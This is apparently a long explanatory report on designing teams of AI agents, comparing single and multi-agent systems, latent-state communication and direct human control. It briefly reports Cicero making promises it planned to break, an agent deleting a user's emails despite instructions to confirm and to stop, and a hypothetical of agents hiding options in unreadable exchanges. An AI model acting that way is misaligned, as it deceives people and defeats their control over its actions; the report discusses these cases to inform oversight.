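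How widely companies use A2A is less clear. The Agentic AI Foundation counts more than 150 organisations supporting it and reports that Huawei has made it the standard link between the assistant on its devices and the agents inside apps. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, finds that only five of 22 AI firms use it. Support from many organisations is weak evidence of wide use, since backing a standard requires little of a company and FIPA also had well-known members.

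### Letting a model translate into a formal language

Some designers let people write in ordinary language and have a model translate it into a formal language that other software can act on. In *LLM+P* (2023), Bo Liu and colleagues used this method for planning problems, such as the order in which a robot should move blocks. A language model translates the description of a problem into PDDL, a language that states which objects exist, how they are arranged and what the goal is. A conventional planning program then searches for a sequence of moves, and the model translates the result back into ordinary language. If the PDDL description is right, the plan is guaranteed to work under the rules it contains. A person still has to write those rules, which state what each action requires and changes. Most of the failures came from translation, for instance when the model left out a fact about the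 starting position and the planner found no solution.

*Code as Policies* (2022), by Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google, had a model write short Python programs to control a robot. These programs can use loops, arithmetic and the robot's own functions for seeing and moving, which makes them far more flexible than a list of skills like SayCan's. They must also turn vague words such as "faster" into numbers, and a programmer can read the code to see which speed the model chose.

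Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, combined a language model with a planning program to play the board game Diplomacy. In the game, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, in a strict notation. The planning program used the board and the conversations to predict the other players' moves, then chose moves for Cicero and proposed moves for the player Cicero was writing to. The language model wrote messages to fit those moves, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would have harmed Cicero's position. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

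Cicero's designers tried to make its messages honest by matching them to moves it planned to make. But Cicero revised its plans during the game, so a sincere promise could become false. Peter Park and colleagues (2024) also found games in which it promised one player something while working with another to break that promise. Tying messages to a plan keeps them consistent with it, but the plan itself may be to betray someone.

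ChatBDI, built by Gatti and colleagues, lets older agents talk to people. These agents run on explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and normally exchange messages in KQML. ChatBDI first asks each agent for the terms it recognizes. When a user types a sentence, the system looks for the closest term and replies "not understood" if nothing is close enough. Otherwise, a language model identifies the sentence's performative and fills in the content. In one demonstration, a person joined an auction among software agents and won with a second bid. The auctioneer handled the person's bids like any others.

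A larger test covered ten subjects, from cooking to banking, using small models that run on a laptop. The system found the right term 83% of the time, the right performative 64% of the time, and the right content 25% of the time. It got both performative and content right in 17.5% of cases. That is close to the 16% expected if the two kinds of error were unrelated (0.64 × 0.25), so a model that correctly identified a message as a question was hardly any more likely to write its content correctly. The scoring was strict, and a misplaced quotation mark or capital letter could count as an error. The best models did much better than average, with over 90% on performatives and 45% on content. Today's leading models would presumably do better still, so the test is more useful for showing which part of the translation is hard than for estimating how often it fails.

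In Agora, which Samuele Marro and colleagues presented in 2024, the agents choose the formal language themselves. Two agents that have not communicated before begin in ordinary language. If they expect to exchange the same kind of message often, one proposes a "protocol document" that describes a format in words. Once both accept it, their language models write code to handle such messages, and the agents return to ordinary language when something unusual comes up. In a demonstration with 100 agents, this cost about a fifth as much as using ordinary language throughout, because the language models were called less often. But each side writes its code from a description in words, and may interpret it differently.

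### Does translation remove the guesswork?

In all these systems, a model has to decide what someone meant before it can produce a formal message, so critics object that a schema only moves the interpretation to an earlier step. An example from Gatti and colleagues shows how easily information can get lost in that step. A user reports a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December, and the system should produce bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255). This term has no place for the currency. The omission does no harm if all the agents bid in euros, but an agent that works in dollars would receive a valid message with the wrong price.

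A required field can encourage guessing. If Nadia's assistant has to enter a maximum price before it can search, it may guess £60, and the number then looks exactly like one she gave.

Supporters reply that a structured message makes the guess easy to find. Nadia would quickly see that both parts of "Maximum price: 60; drinks included: no" were wrong. Software can compare the same field at every step and show that the 60 first appeared in the orchestrator's message. A "source" field could separate what the user said from what an agent assumed, and a schema that accepts "unknown" would remove the need to invent a number.

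This reply is convincing about the price but much less so about the noise. Nadia could correct a wrong number because the form had a field for it. If the form has no field for a quiet room, it won't record her father's poor hearing, and seeing every field filled in may even reassure her. Designers can add a field for "other requirements", but its contents would again be in ordinary language.

Burgess developed promise theory to describe cooperation between independent agents. In this theory, each agent has its own language, and nobody can make two agents' languages identical without their consent. Even words they share may mean something different to each. Neither agent can determine the effect of a message alone, because one offers something, the other accepts some of it, and only the part that is both offered and accepted has any effect. Burgess calls the result the "Downstream Principle",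 meaning that the receiver ultimately decides what a message achieves.

Two agents running on the same language model share a vocabulary, but they can still have this problem because each interprets a message in light of its own context. Nadia's orchestrator could look up her past conversations to work out what "nice" means to her, but a subagent that started with an empty context would have only the word itself, even though it ran on the same model.

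Burgess describes a trade-off between small and large languages. A small language can give each word an exact meaning, as military signals do, but it can express little, and both sides must have learned the same version. A large language lets agents explain themselves, though they may need to talk for some time before they mean the same thing. The small language is enough for a price, a date or a deposit. The agents would need the large one for a request like "nice", and at least one of them would have to ask what it means.

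## The case for one agent and few handoffs

If the brief had included a field for diet, the search subagent might have learned that Nadia's sister is vegetarian. Another solution is to have one agent handle everything from the request to the booking, so that no brief is needed and the message about her sister stays in the agent's context the whole time.

Designers who favour this approach argue that every handoff loses context, so an agent with the whole record should do as much of the work as possible. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the best-known version of the argument. Walden Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In his example, an orchestrator splits the job of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One has to make a moving background with green pipes, but it misreads the task and draws scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros.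 The other, asked for a bird that flies up and down, makes one that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

Giving each subagent a copy of the original request would help only a little. By the time an orchestrator splits a job, it has usually exchanged several messages with the user and looked things up, and any of those details can change what a subtask means. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full record of an agent's work. But two subagents with the same full record can still produce a bird and a background in clashing styles, because each makes choices after the handoff that the other cannot see. A single agent that works through the steps in order avoids both problems.

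Anthropic's August 2026 research on groups of agents tested how well they decide when information is divided among them. Four agents discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of cases, and groups running other models in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The test is harsher than most real work because the shared facts always favour the worse option. Still, most groups failed to use the information even though their agents were free to share all of it.

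### Putting the specialists back into one agent

Graham Neubig made a similar case for OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, written when GPT-4o was still a leading model. The example is CodeR, a team of five agents that share one language model. One plans, one reproduces the bug, one finds the files responsible, one edits them and one checks the result. The checker can't search for other affected files because the search tools belong to a different agent. If the agent that finds the files passes on only a summary, the editor may lack information it needs.

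Neubig would give one agent general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web, together with all the specialists' instructions. This makes the prompt very long, which costs more and can distract the model. Neubig suggested that the agent could retrieve only the relevant instructions, but knew of little research on how to do this.

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommends that an agent start with short descriptions of its tools and its "skills" (sets of instructions for particular jobs), and load the full versions only when it needs them. Anthropic found that large companies often let each department build its own subagent and then put an orchestrator over them, so that the system resembled the company's organisation chart. One company had a dozen specialist subagents inside its customer-facing agent and found it hard to keep their style consistent.

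Anthropic reports that in comparisons at several companies, one agent with skills frequently did better work than a team of subagents or a single giant prompt, often at a lower cost. It also says one customer's tasks ran about twice as fast with a single agent. As the German site KIberblick points out in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), Anthropic does not name these customers, so outsiders cannot check the comparisons. Many of the subagents also seem to have been created because the company had a matching department, which would make them easy to improve on.

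### A team that reads more

The day after Yan's post appeared in June 2025, Anthropic made the opposite case for a different kind of work in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. In this system, a lead agent plans a search and starts several subagents, which look for information at the same time, each in its own context. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. For example, when asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

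The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. The 90.2% therefore includes the benefit of using more tokens as well as the benefit of teamwork, and doesn't show how a single agent with the same token budget would have done. Next Gen Operator's *When one agent beats your multi-agent system*, a newsletter article, describes a Stanford comparison that equalised the budgets. Across five kinds of team and three families of models, the single agent did at least as well as the teams.

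A single agent would still have been slower. Running searches in parallel cut Anthropic's research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

The research system had trouble with handoffs too. At first the lead agent wrote briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Anthropic also warned that most coding is a poor fit for teams of agents because it has fewer independent parts than research. Yan accepted subagents that only answer a well-defined question. He and Anthropic therefore disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest.

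### How teams of agents fail

By 2025, many teams of agents scored little better on standard tests than a single agent did. To explain this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 traces (step-by-step records of a system's work) from seven frameworks for building such teams. They closely studied 150 traces and identified 14 kinds of failure. Annotators agreed closely on how to apply these categories, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement.

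The 14 kinds fall into three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises:

- **System design issues.** An agent breaks the specification of its task or role, or the system lacks a proper rule for when to stop.
- **Inter-agent misalignment.** Agents restart a conversation, drift away from the task or ignore what another agent told them.
- **Task verification.** Nobody checks the result properly, or the check itself is wrong.

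Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% of the failures, according to Next Gen Operator, and the other two groups make up the rest. *ToMAS* (2026) interprets the same data as evidence that most failures come from poor specifications and coordination rather than weak models.

The 32.3% is a poor measure of how much context is lost in handoffs. Cemri and colleagues count the loss of conversation history as a design issue, so some lost context falls outside the misalignment group. That group also includes cases where an agent ignores a message, though nothing was lost in transit. The other two groups include mistakes that a single agent can make, such as repeating a step or checking its work badly. All the traces come from teams, so we can't tell from them how often one agent would have failed at the same tasks. As *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes, these teams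 had a shared orchestrator and workspace, so the traces don't cover agents that work for different people.

### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tasks and tools. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets agents exchange some messages directly. Each member of a team had fewer steps than the single agent, to keep the total budgets roughly equal.

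The results ranged from large gains to large losses. The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent, so +80.8% in financial analysis means the rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1.2% |
| Work on a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
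| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did 9.2% better than single agents at web research and 5.6% better at office tasks. On the sixth set, fixing faults in real software, every kind of team did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per combination for the software and command-line tests, so small differences there are weak evidence.

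The financial questions had parts that agents could research separately, such as company filings and news about a merger. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up a recipe takes a single step and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages about the other two jobs used up budget the team needed for the task itself.

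Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This is only a rough rule, since single agents completed 62.9% of the office tasks and decentralised teams still improved on that. The formula the researchers fitted to their results explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations they held back to test it. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best. If the 45% rule holds, teams would help less on these tasks today, though people also give newer agents harder tasks.

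The study's most striking figures describe how errors grow. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, and they credit the difference to the orchestrator's checks. These figures are estimates of the extra work that failures of coordination cause, based on the tokens in the traces. They do not mean that an independent team gives 17 times as many wrong answers. A second measure compares final results:

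error amplification = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

Overall, teams fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, so if a single agent fails at half its tasks, a team fails at 55% to 65%. But teams did better than single agents in some cases and worse in others. In financial analysis, centralised teams failed at 36.9% of tasks and single agents at 65.1%, a ratio of 0.57. In Minecraft planning, independent teams failed at 83% and single agents at 43.2%, a ratio of 1.92.

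### Hunting for flaws and building a game

Two of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments used far larger teams. In the first, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the agents could talk on a shared forum and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

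With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or roughly 310,000 per flaw. But the independent agents had to search the core directories of each project, while the coordinated agents could look anywhere and found about half of their flaws outside those directories. Within the core directories, the two groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Much of the coordinated agents' apparent advantage may therefore come from being free to search where flaws were easy to find.

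Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the independent agents found nine that the much larger search missed. The coordinated agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this approach to outperform uncoordinated searching in future. The choice of model also mattered a lot, since a coordinated group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

A flaw that one agent misses in its file does not spoil another agent's work on a different file. Anthropic's second experiment removed that advantage by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an open-world fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents submitted pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code, and had to merge them into a single version. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests merged fell steeply as the groups grew. With 80 agents, the Sonnet group opened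 876 pull requests and the Opus group opened 980, and both groups merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged their work and shared a good deal of code. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Merge rate was also a poor measure of the product's quality, since every group made a bad game with a confusing interface and no way to play at human speed.

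### The value of an empty context

An agent that keeps the whole record in one place tends to make worse decisions as its context grows, and a long enough job will eventually fill that context. Yan suggested in 2025 that a second model could compress the history into its main details and decisions, but warned that this is hard to get right. An agent that continues from such a summary also depends on a handoff, even if the handoff is from its own earlier session.

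*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) revises the original advice. Cognition now uses several agents on a job, but only one writes the code while the others give advice. One of these helpers reviews Devin's finished work and finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe. To Yan's surprise, the reviewer does best when it shares no context with Devin, because it has less text to process and can question choices that Devin accepted, including bad ones in the user's instructions. Devin then uses its fuller context to decide which of the reviewer's complaints to act on.

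This is an exception to the rule that agents should share everything. A reviewer that had read the orchestrator's brief might have accepted £60 as Nadia's budget, while one that saw only her original message and the booking could have asked where the number came from.

Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026) that the main benefit of subagents is keeping material out of the orchestrator's context, which he considers more important than speed. Garg calls the work exploratory and bases it on a single incident. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, has stronger evidence, from experiments in which agents had to write whole programs. In long runs, a single agent that regularly restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than one that kept its conversation. A single agent may therefore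 be able to get some of the benefit of a subagent's fresh context by restarting.

Zhang also found that, on randomly chosen tasks, teams of subagents raised the share of hidden tests that the programs passed by 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. The gain was larger on hard tasks, but a single agent recovered most of that gain at far lower cost when Zhang added one sentence telling it to examine a working example of the program first. Newer models check more of their own work, and the benefit of subagents shrank between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) found similar results on another coding test. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and only one of the four comparisons, with GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, showed a statistically significant difference in score. The extra money could instead pay for a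 single agent to reason for longer.

### When a handoff is worth its cost

Teams helped most on tasks whose parts agents could finish without knowing each other's results, such as searches for board members, company filings and security flaws. An agent can also add another agent's finding to a list more easily than it can combine two half-built programs. When each step depends on the one before, as in Minecraft, a team spends its effort on messages and gains nothing from working in parallel.

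A task having independent parts is not enough to justify a team of agents, because a single agent could work through the parts in turn. A team is worth using when the material does not fit in one context window, when the answer is urgent, or when a single agent keeps failing and a better prompt does not help. Checking is different because a reviewer needs only the request and the result, so a short handoff that leaves out the earlier reasoning can be better than a full one.

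By these standards, Nadia's assistant had little reason to use a subagent. The search took one database query, and the query and her old messages would have fitted easily into a single context. If she had wanted a wedding venue, several subagents could have checked dozens of places at once, each with a copy of her request, while the assistant alone chose and booked one.

One handoff would remain in either case, because the booking agent works for the restaurant and Nadia's assistant cannot take over its work. Neubig accepts separate agents when they act for different people or when one has access to privileged information.

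## The case for exchanging internal states instead of words

Using a single agent avoids most handoffs, but some researchers would keep the handoffs and change what passes through them, because they think information is lost when models put it into words. A language model computes with long lists of numbers and turns them into words, and the next model has to turn those words back into its own numbers. If the models exchanged the numbers directly, which researchers call latent communication, they might lose less information and wouldn't have to spend time writing messages.

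### From numbers to words and back

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through layers, each of which updates them using the earlier tokens. The vector that comes out of a layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to score every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Only the chosen token goes into the message. If "quiet" and "lively" had almost equal scores, the reader sees one of them and can't tell how close the choice was.

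*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 methods, estimates that one token conveys about 15 bits of information, while one hidden state can hold more than 40,000. This comparison overstates the advantage of hidden states, because the larger figure is the vector's storage capacity, much of which may hold nothing useful. Liu also concedes that a message can contain many tokens. Nadia's orchestrator left out the word "vegetarian" even though it had room to include it.

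A larger benefit may come from what models store while they read. In each layer, a model calculates a "key" and a "value" for every token. To process a later token, the model compares that token with the earlier keys to find relevant tokens, then draws on their values. Keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the model saves them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them for every new token. The cache covers everything the model has read and written so far.

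An agent that hands over its cache therefore hands over its whole context. Nadia's search subagent would have received her original request along with the orchestrator's interpretation of it. A "fork" in Claude Code also gives a subagent the whole conversation, so agents can get this benefit while still communicating in text.

### Merging one model's cache with another's

Different models have different caches, and one can't read another's without conversion. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a separate network, the "fuser", to do this. One model, the Sharer, helps another, the Receiver, to answer a question:

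1. Both models read the question, and each builds its own cache.
2. The fuser pairs up the models' layers, starting from the last, and combines each pair of caches into a form that suits the Receiver.
3. A gate on each layer lets the result through or blocks it.
4. The fuser adds whatever gets through to the Receiver's own cache, and the Receiver writes the answer.

new cache = Receiver's cache + gate × fuser(Receiver's cache, Sharer's cache)

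Adding to the Receiver's cache was essential. Replacing it with a converted copy of the Sharer's reduced accuracy to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

The main tests used four sets of multiple-choice questions and a small Receiver with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The Receiver's average accuracy was 37.0% alone, 42.6% with a written message from one equally small Sharer, and 48.0% with a cache merged from both models. On one test, the text version took 1.6 seconds per question and the cache version took less than half a second. The Sharer took 1.3 seconds to write its message, while merging the caches took 0.09 seconds.

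The second model's knowledge seems to explain little of this gain. When Fu and colleagues used a copy of the Receiver as its own Sharer, accuracy still reached 46.4%. Training the Receiver on the same examples without a Sharer gave only 41.5%, so most of the gain probably comes from the fuser and the extra pass over the question.

### Teams that write only the final answer

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, removed text from every stage except the last. In their system, LatentMAS, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence, all on the same model. The planner does not pick tokens. It feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, and repeats this for up to 80 steps. A hidden state differs from the vectors a model normally takes as input, so LatentMAS first multiplies it by a fixed matrix:

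next input = hidden state × Wₐ, where Wₐ ≈ (inverse of W_out) × W_in

The table W_out turns hidden states into token scores, and the table W_in turns tokens into input vectors. The matrix roughly undoes the first conversion and applies the second, without choosing a token. The planner then passes its whole cache to the critic, which places it in front of its own cache, and so on until the solver writes the answer. None of this requires training.

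The study's headline accuracy gain of "up to 14.6%" is over a single model. Compared with a similar team that exchanged text, LatentMAS was 2.8% more accurate (about 1.5 percentage points) when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6% more accurate when specialists reported to a summariser. LatentMAS also used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens than the text teams and answered about four times as fast, though a single model was faster than LatentMAS on most of the tests.

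Other systems train the links between agents. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) uses a small trained adapter to convert hidden states, then puts them between two marker tokens in the receiver's input. Some single models run the same layers several times, and Zou, Pan and colleagues extend this idea to teams in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Their system, RecursiveMAS, connects models from different families in a loop. The last agent's hidden states return to the first for another round, and only the final round produces text.

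*Vision Wormhole* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends messages through a model's image input. A model that takes images already accepts vectors that don't correspond to words, so a trained adapter can write one model's hidden states where another expects an image.

The table compares each system with agents that exchange text.

| System | Models connected | Tests | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
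| Cache-to-Cache, Fu and colleagues | Pairs of different models | Four multiple-choice sets | +3.1 to +5.4 points | 2.5 times as fast |
| LatentMAS, Zou and colleagues | Copies of one model | Nine sets, including maths, science and coding | +2.8% and +4.6% | 4 to 4.3 times as fast |
| Vision Wormhole, Liu and colleagues | Four families of models | Nine sets, including maths, science and coding | +6.0 points | 1.69 times as fast |
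| RecursiveMAS, Zou and colleagues | Several families of models | Maths, science, medicine and coding | +3.4 to +7.2 points | 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast |

RecursiveMAS also used 34.6% to 75.6% fewer tokens than its text version. Its headline gain of 8.3% is measured against the strongest rival method on each of six tests. The gain is about 5.7 percentage points, and roughly two thirds of it comes from two sets of problems from a mathematics contest.

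In *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the sender generates a message as usual, but the receiver gets the hidden states behind the last 64 tokens instead of the words. A rotation calculated from the message itself fits these states to the receiver's input, so no training is needed. StateBridge had the best average score on all four models tested, by 2.4 to 2.9 points. However, the sender still spends time generating its message.

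### Does the receiver use the message?

A team differs from a single agent in its prompts and amount of computation, as well as its messages. To separate these effects, *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) kept LatentMAS's sequence of prompts but removed the hidden-state messages. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests.

| What earlier agents pass on | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
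| Their prompts only | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Prompts and hidden states (LatentMAS) | 72.9% | 64.2% |
| Prompts and text | 80.6% | 83.0% |

Adding the hidden states made both teams worse, and the text teams did best. With the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on one coding test fell from 82% to 30%.

Much of that damage came from the matrix Wₐ. The smaller model uses the same table for input and output, so the matrix changes almost nothing. The larger model has two unrelated tables, and the matrix converts poorly between them. Without the matrix, the larger model's accuracy recovered to 81.5%, still no better than passing on the prompts alone. The smaller model lost accuracy with more hidden-state steps, falling from 79.5% with one step to 64.3% with 80 steps.

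These results conflict with the original study, in which the matrix improved accuracy. Yang and colleagues ran their main comparison only once, but the losses were statistically significant on four of the seven tests for each model. Peng and colleagues also found that LatentMAS did badly on OLMo3-7B, a model from another family, averaging 55.1% compared with 73.9% for a text team. LatentMAS's small advantage over text therefore seems unreliable.

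*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested LatentMAS by giving the receiving model messages about the wrong problem. On 60 competition maths problems, the right messages raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15 points, but messages about other problems still raised it by 8.3. More than half the gain therefore didn't depend on the message being about the right problem. On easier arithmetic, the wrong messages lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and switching to the right ones recovered 5.2 of those points. The pattern changed with the larger model, and the samples were small.

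LatentLens does not cover systems with trained links, which may do better. But training can also help teams that use text. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) compared a trained latent channel with a text team trained on the same data, and both scored 76.7% on a 2024 mathematics contest.

### Shorthand as a middle course

Agents can save time while still using text if they write shorter messages. In *Beyond Natural Language*, an early study with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave two agents different parts of the information needed to answer a question and told them to choose a more compact format than ordinary prose. In such a format, Nadia's orchestrator might have written "FIND table; n=8; Fri 19:30; max=£60pp".

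In the best case, the average conversation shrank from 345.5 tokens to 94.3, a cut of 72.7%, and the answers matched the reference answers slightly better than before. In the other five cases in the main comparison, conversations were 9.4% to 41.1% shorter, and the answers were at least as good. The agents' formats resembled KQML, an agent language from the 1990s, although nobody had told them to use it.

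Shorthand like this works between any two models that read text, even if different companies sell them, and a person can usually decipher it. It removes padding but doesn't prevent wrong guesses, so the invented £60 would still have arrived, only sooner. *HyLaT* (2026) proposes another compromise, a protocol that combines text with hidden states.

### Access to the inside of every model

All the latent methods must read numbers from inside one model and insert them into another. Companies that sell online access to their models generally don't allow this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this arrangement "black-box access", in which outsiders can send queries and see the outputs but not the model's weights or intermediate computations. An agent built on Claude therefore can't pass its cache to one built on GPT. A vendor could use a latent channel between its own agents, and anyone can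 build one between open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run.

Work in 2026 has made it easier to connect different open models. If every pair needs its own converter in each direction, ten models need 90 converters. Vision Wormhole gives each model one adapter and translates all messages through a shared format, so ten models need only ten adapters and some simple conversions. Replacing one agent's model can break its links to the others. *LatBridge* (2026) keeps the links that still work and trains only the missing ones. Neither method gives outsiders access to a closed model's internal states, so that limit remains for services from different vendors.

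Even if Nadia's assistant could send its cache to the restaurant's booking agent, it would have another reason not to, because the cache covers the assistant's whole context, including anything she has said about what she can afford. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches instead of text could improve privacy, but a receiver that can use a cache has, in effect, read the text behind it. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that sends only selected parts of the cache and largely preserves performance, though it is designed for efficiency rather than secrecy.

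### Unreadable drafts and readable plans

Liu recommends text wherever people need to oversee the work. Eric Drexler, a researcher who wrote about the question while at Oxford, would require it only for some of that work. In his "open agency" model, several AI models propose different plans, and independent critics test and compare them. People choose a plan with the critics' help, and other agents carry it out in small steps, with fixed budgets and deadlines. The same AI model can fill several of these roles. Drexler calls the wider idea a "role architecture", in which each role has set inputs and a limited range of actions, so that one mistake does limited damage. One of his examples is travel planning, where the only action is to make reservations. Nadia's dinner would fit this pattern too.

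Drexler accepts that the models drafting proposals may exchange messages no person can read. He argues that ordinary language is inadequate for design and analysis even among people, and that most drafts get thrown away. But a plan must describe concrete actions, because other agents have to carry it out. "Plans are not Transformer activations," Drexler writes, and he would treat a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. He expects that capable AI systems could translate the unreadable messages, but thinks it unwise to rely on this.

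One objection is that people can test only the plans they receive. Suppose the drafting models favour restaurants that pay a commission and offer Nadia three of them. All three plans are clear and affordable, and they pass every test. The models dropped a quieter restaurant during an exchange she can't read, and the plans don't mention it. A written discussion might have, although such records may not show a model's real reasons.

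One reply is that Drexler's model uses several different sources of proposals, so a restaurant that one leaves out may appear in another's list. Nadia could also ask for more options, and a critic could compare the list with a full directory. These checks work well for restaurants, but there is no directory of all the possible ways to design a factory, so people would depend on the drafting models being independent of each other.

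Latent channels make it harder to keep agents' proposals independent. LatentMAS and StateBridge run every agent on the same model, so the agents probably share biases. RecursiveMAS trains the links between its agents together. To preserve independence, designers would have to allow unreadable messages only within separate drafting groups and require text between the groups and their critics.

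## The case for direct human control over delegation in words

A person who chooses between written plans still depends on how agents describe those plans. Supporters of direct control would rather let people see the actual options and act on them with buttons, sliders and forms, using language as a supplement. Nadia would look at a map of restaurants, drag one slider for price and another for noise, and press a button to book. She could cancel the booking with another button.

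They also distrust words as a way of setting limits. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text in the agent's context. If the software had locked the delete function until she pressed a button, the agent could not have deleted the messages even if it ignored her.

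### Shneiderman and Maes in 1997

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect at once and can reverse it. He defended the idea against Pattie Maes of MIT, who built software agents, in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). One of his examples was FilmFinder, which plots 1,500 films by year and popularity. Users move sliders to remove films that are too long or in the wrong genre, and the display changes within a tenth of a second.

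A similar display of 4,700 young offenders showed some odd lines, which the researchers took for a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found a group arrested in drug raids and put on treatment plans at the same time. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might notice. But his main concern was that people take responsibility for their decisions, which he thought they would do if they could understand, predict and control what the system did.

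Maes replied that the web was too big and changeable to display in this way, and that most new users had no training and too much to keep track of. People also don't want to do some jobs themselves. Maes would not repair a car engine even with a perfect interface for it. An agent could learn what its user liked and work while the user did something else. For example, someone selling a second-hand CD could tell one of Maes's agents to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months.

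Maes and Shneiderman agreed on much. Maes said that users needed good direct controls alongside agents and should be able to bypass an agent. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight, as a car engine does, as long as the controls stay predictable. Maes also worked on tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. That defence doesn't cover agents that pay deposits and delete files, because their mistakes can do more harm.

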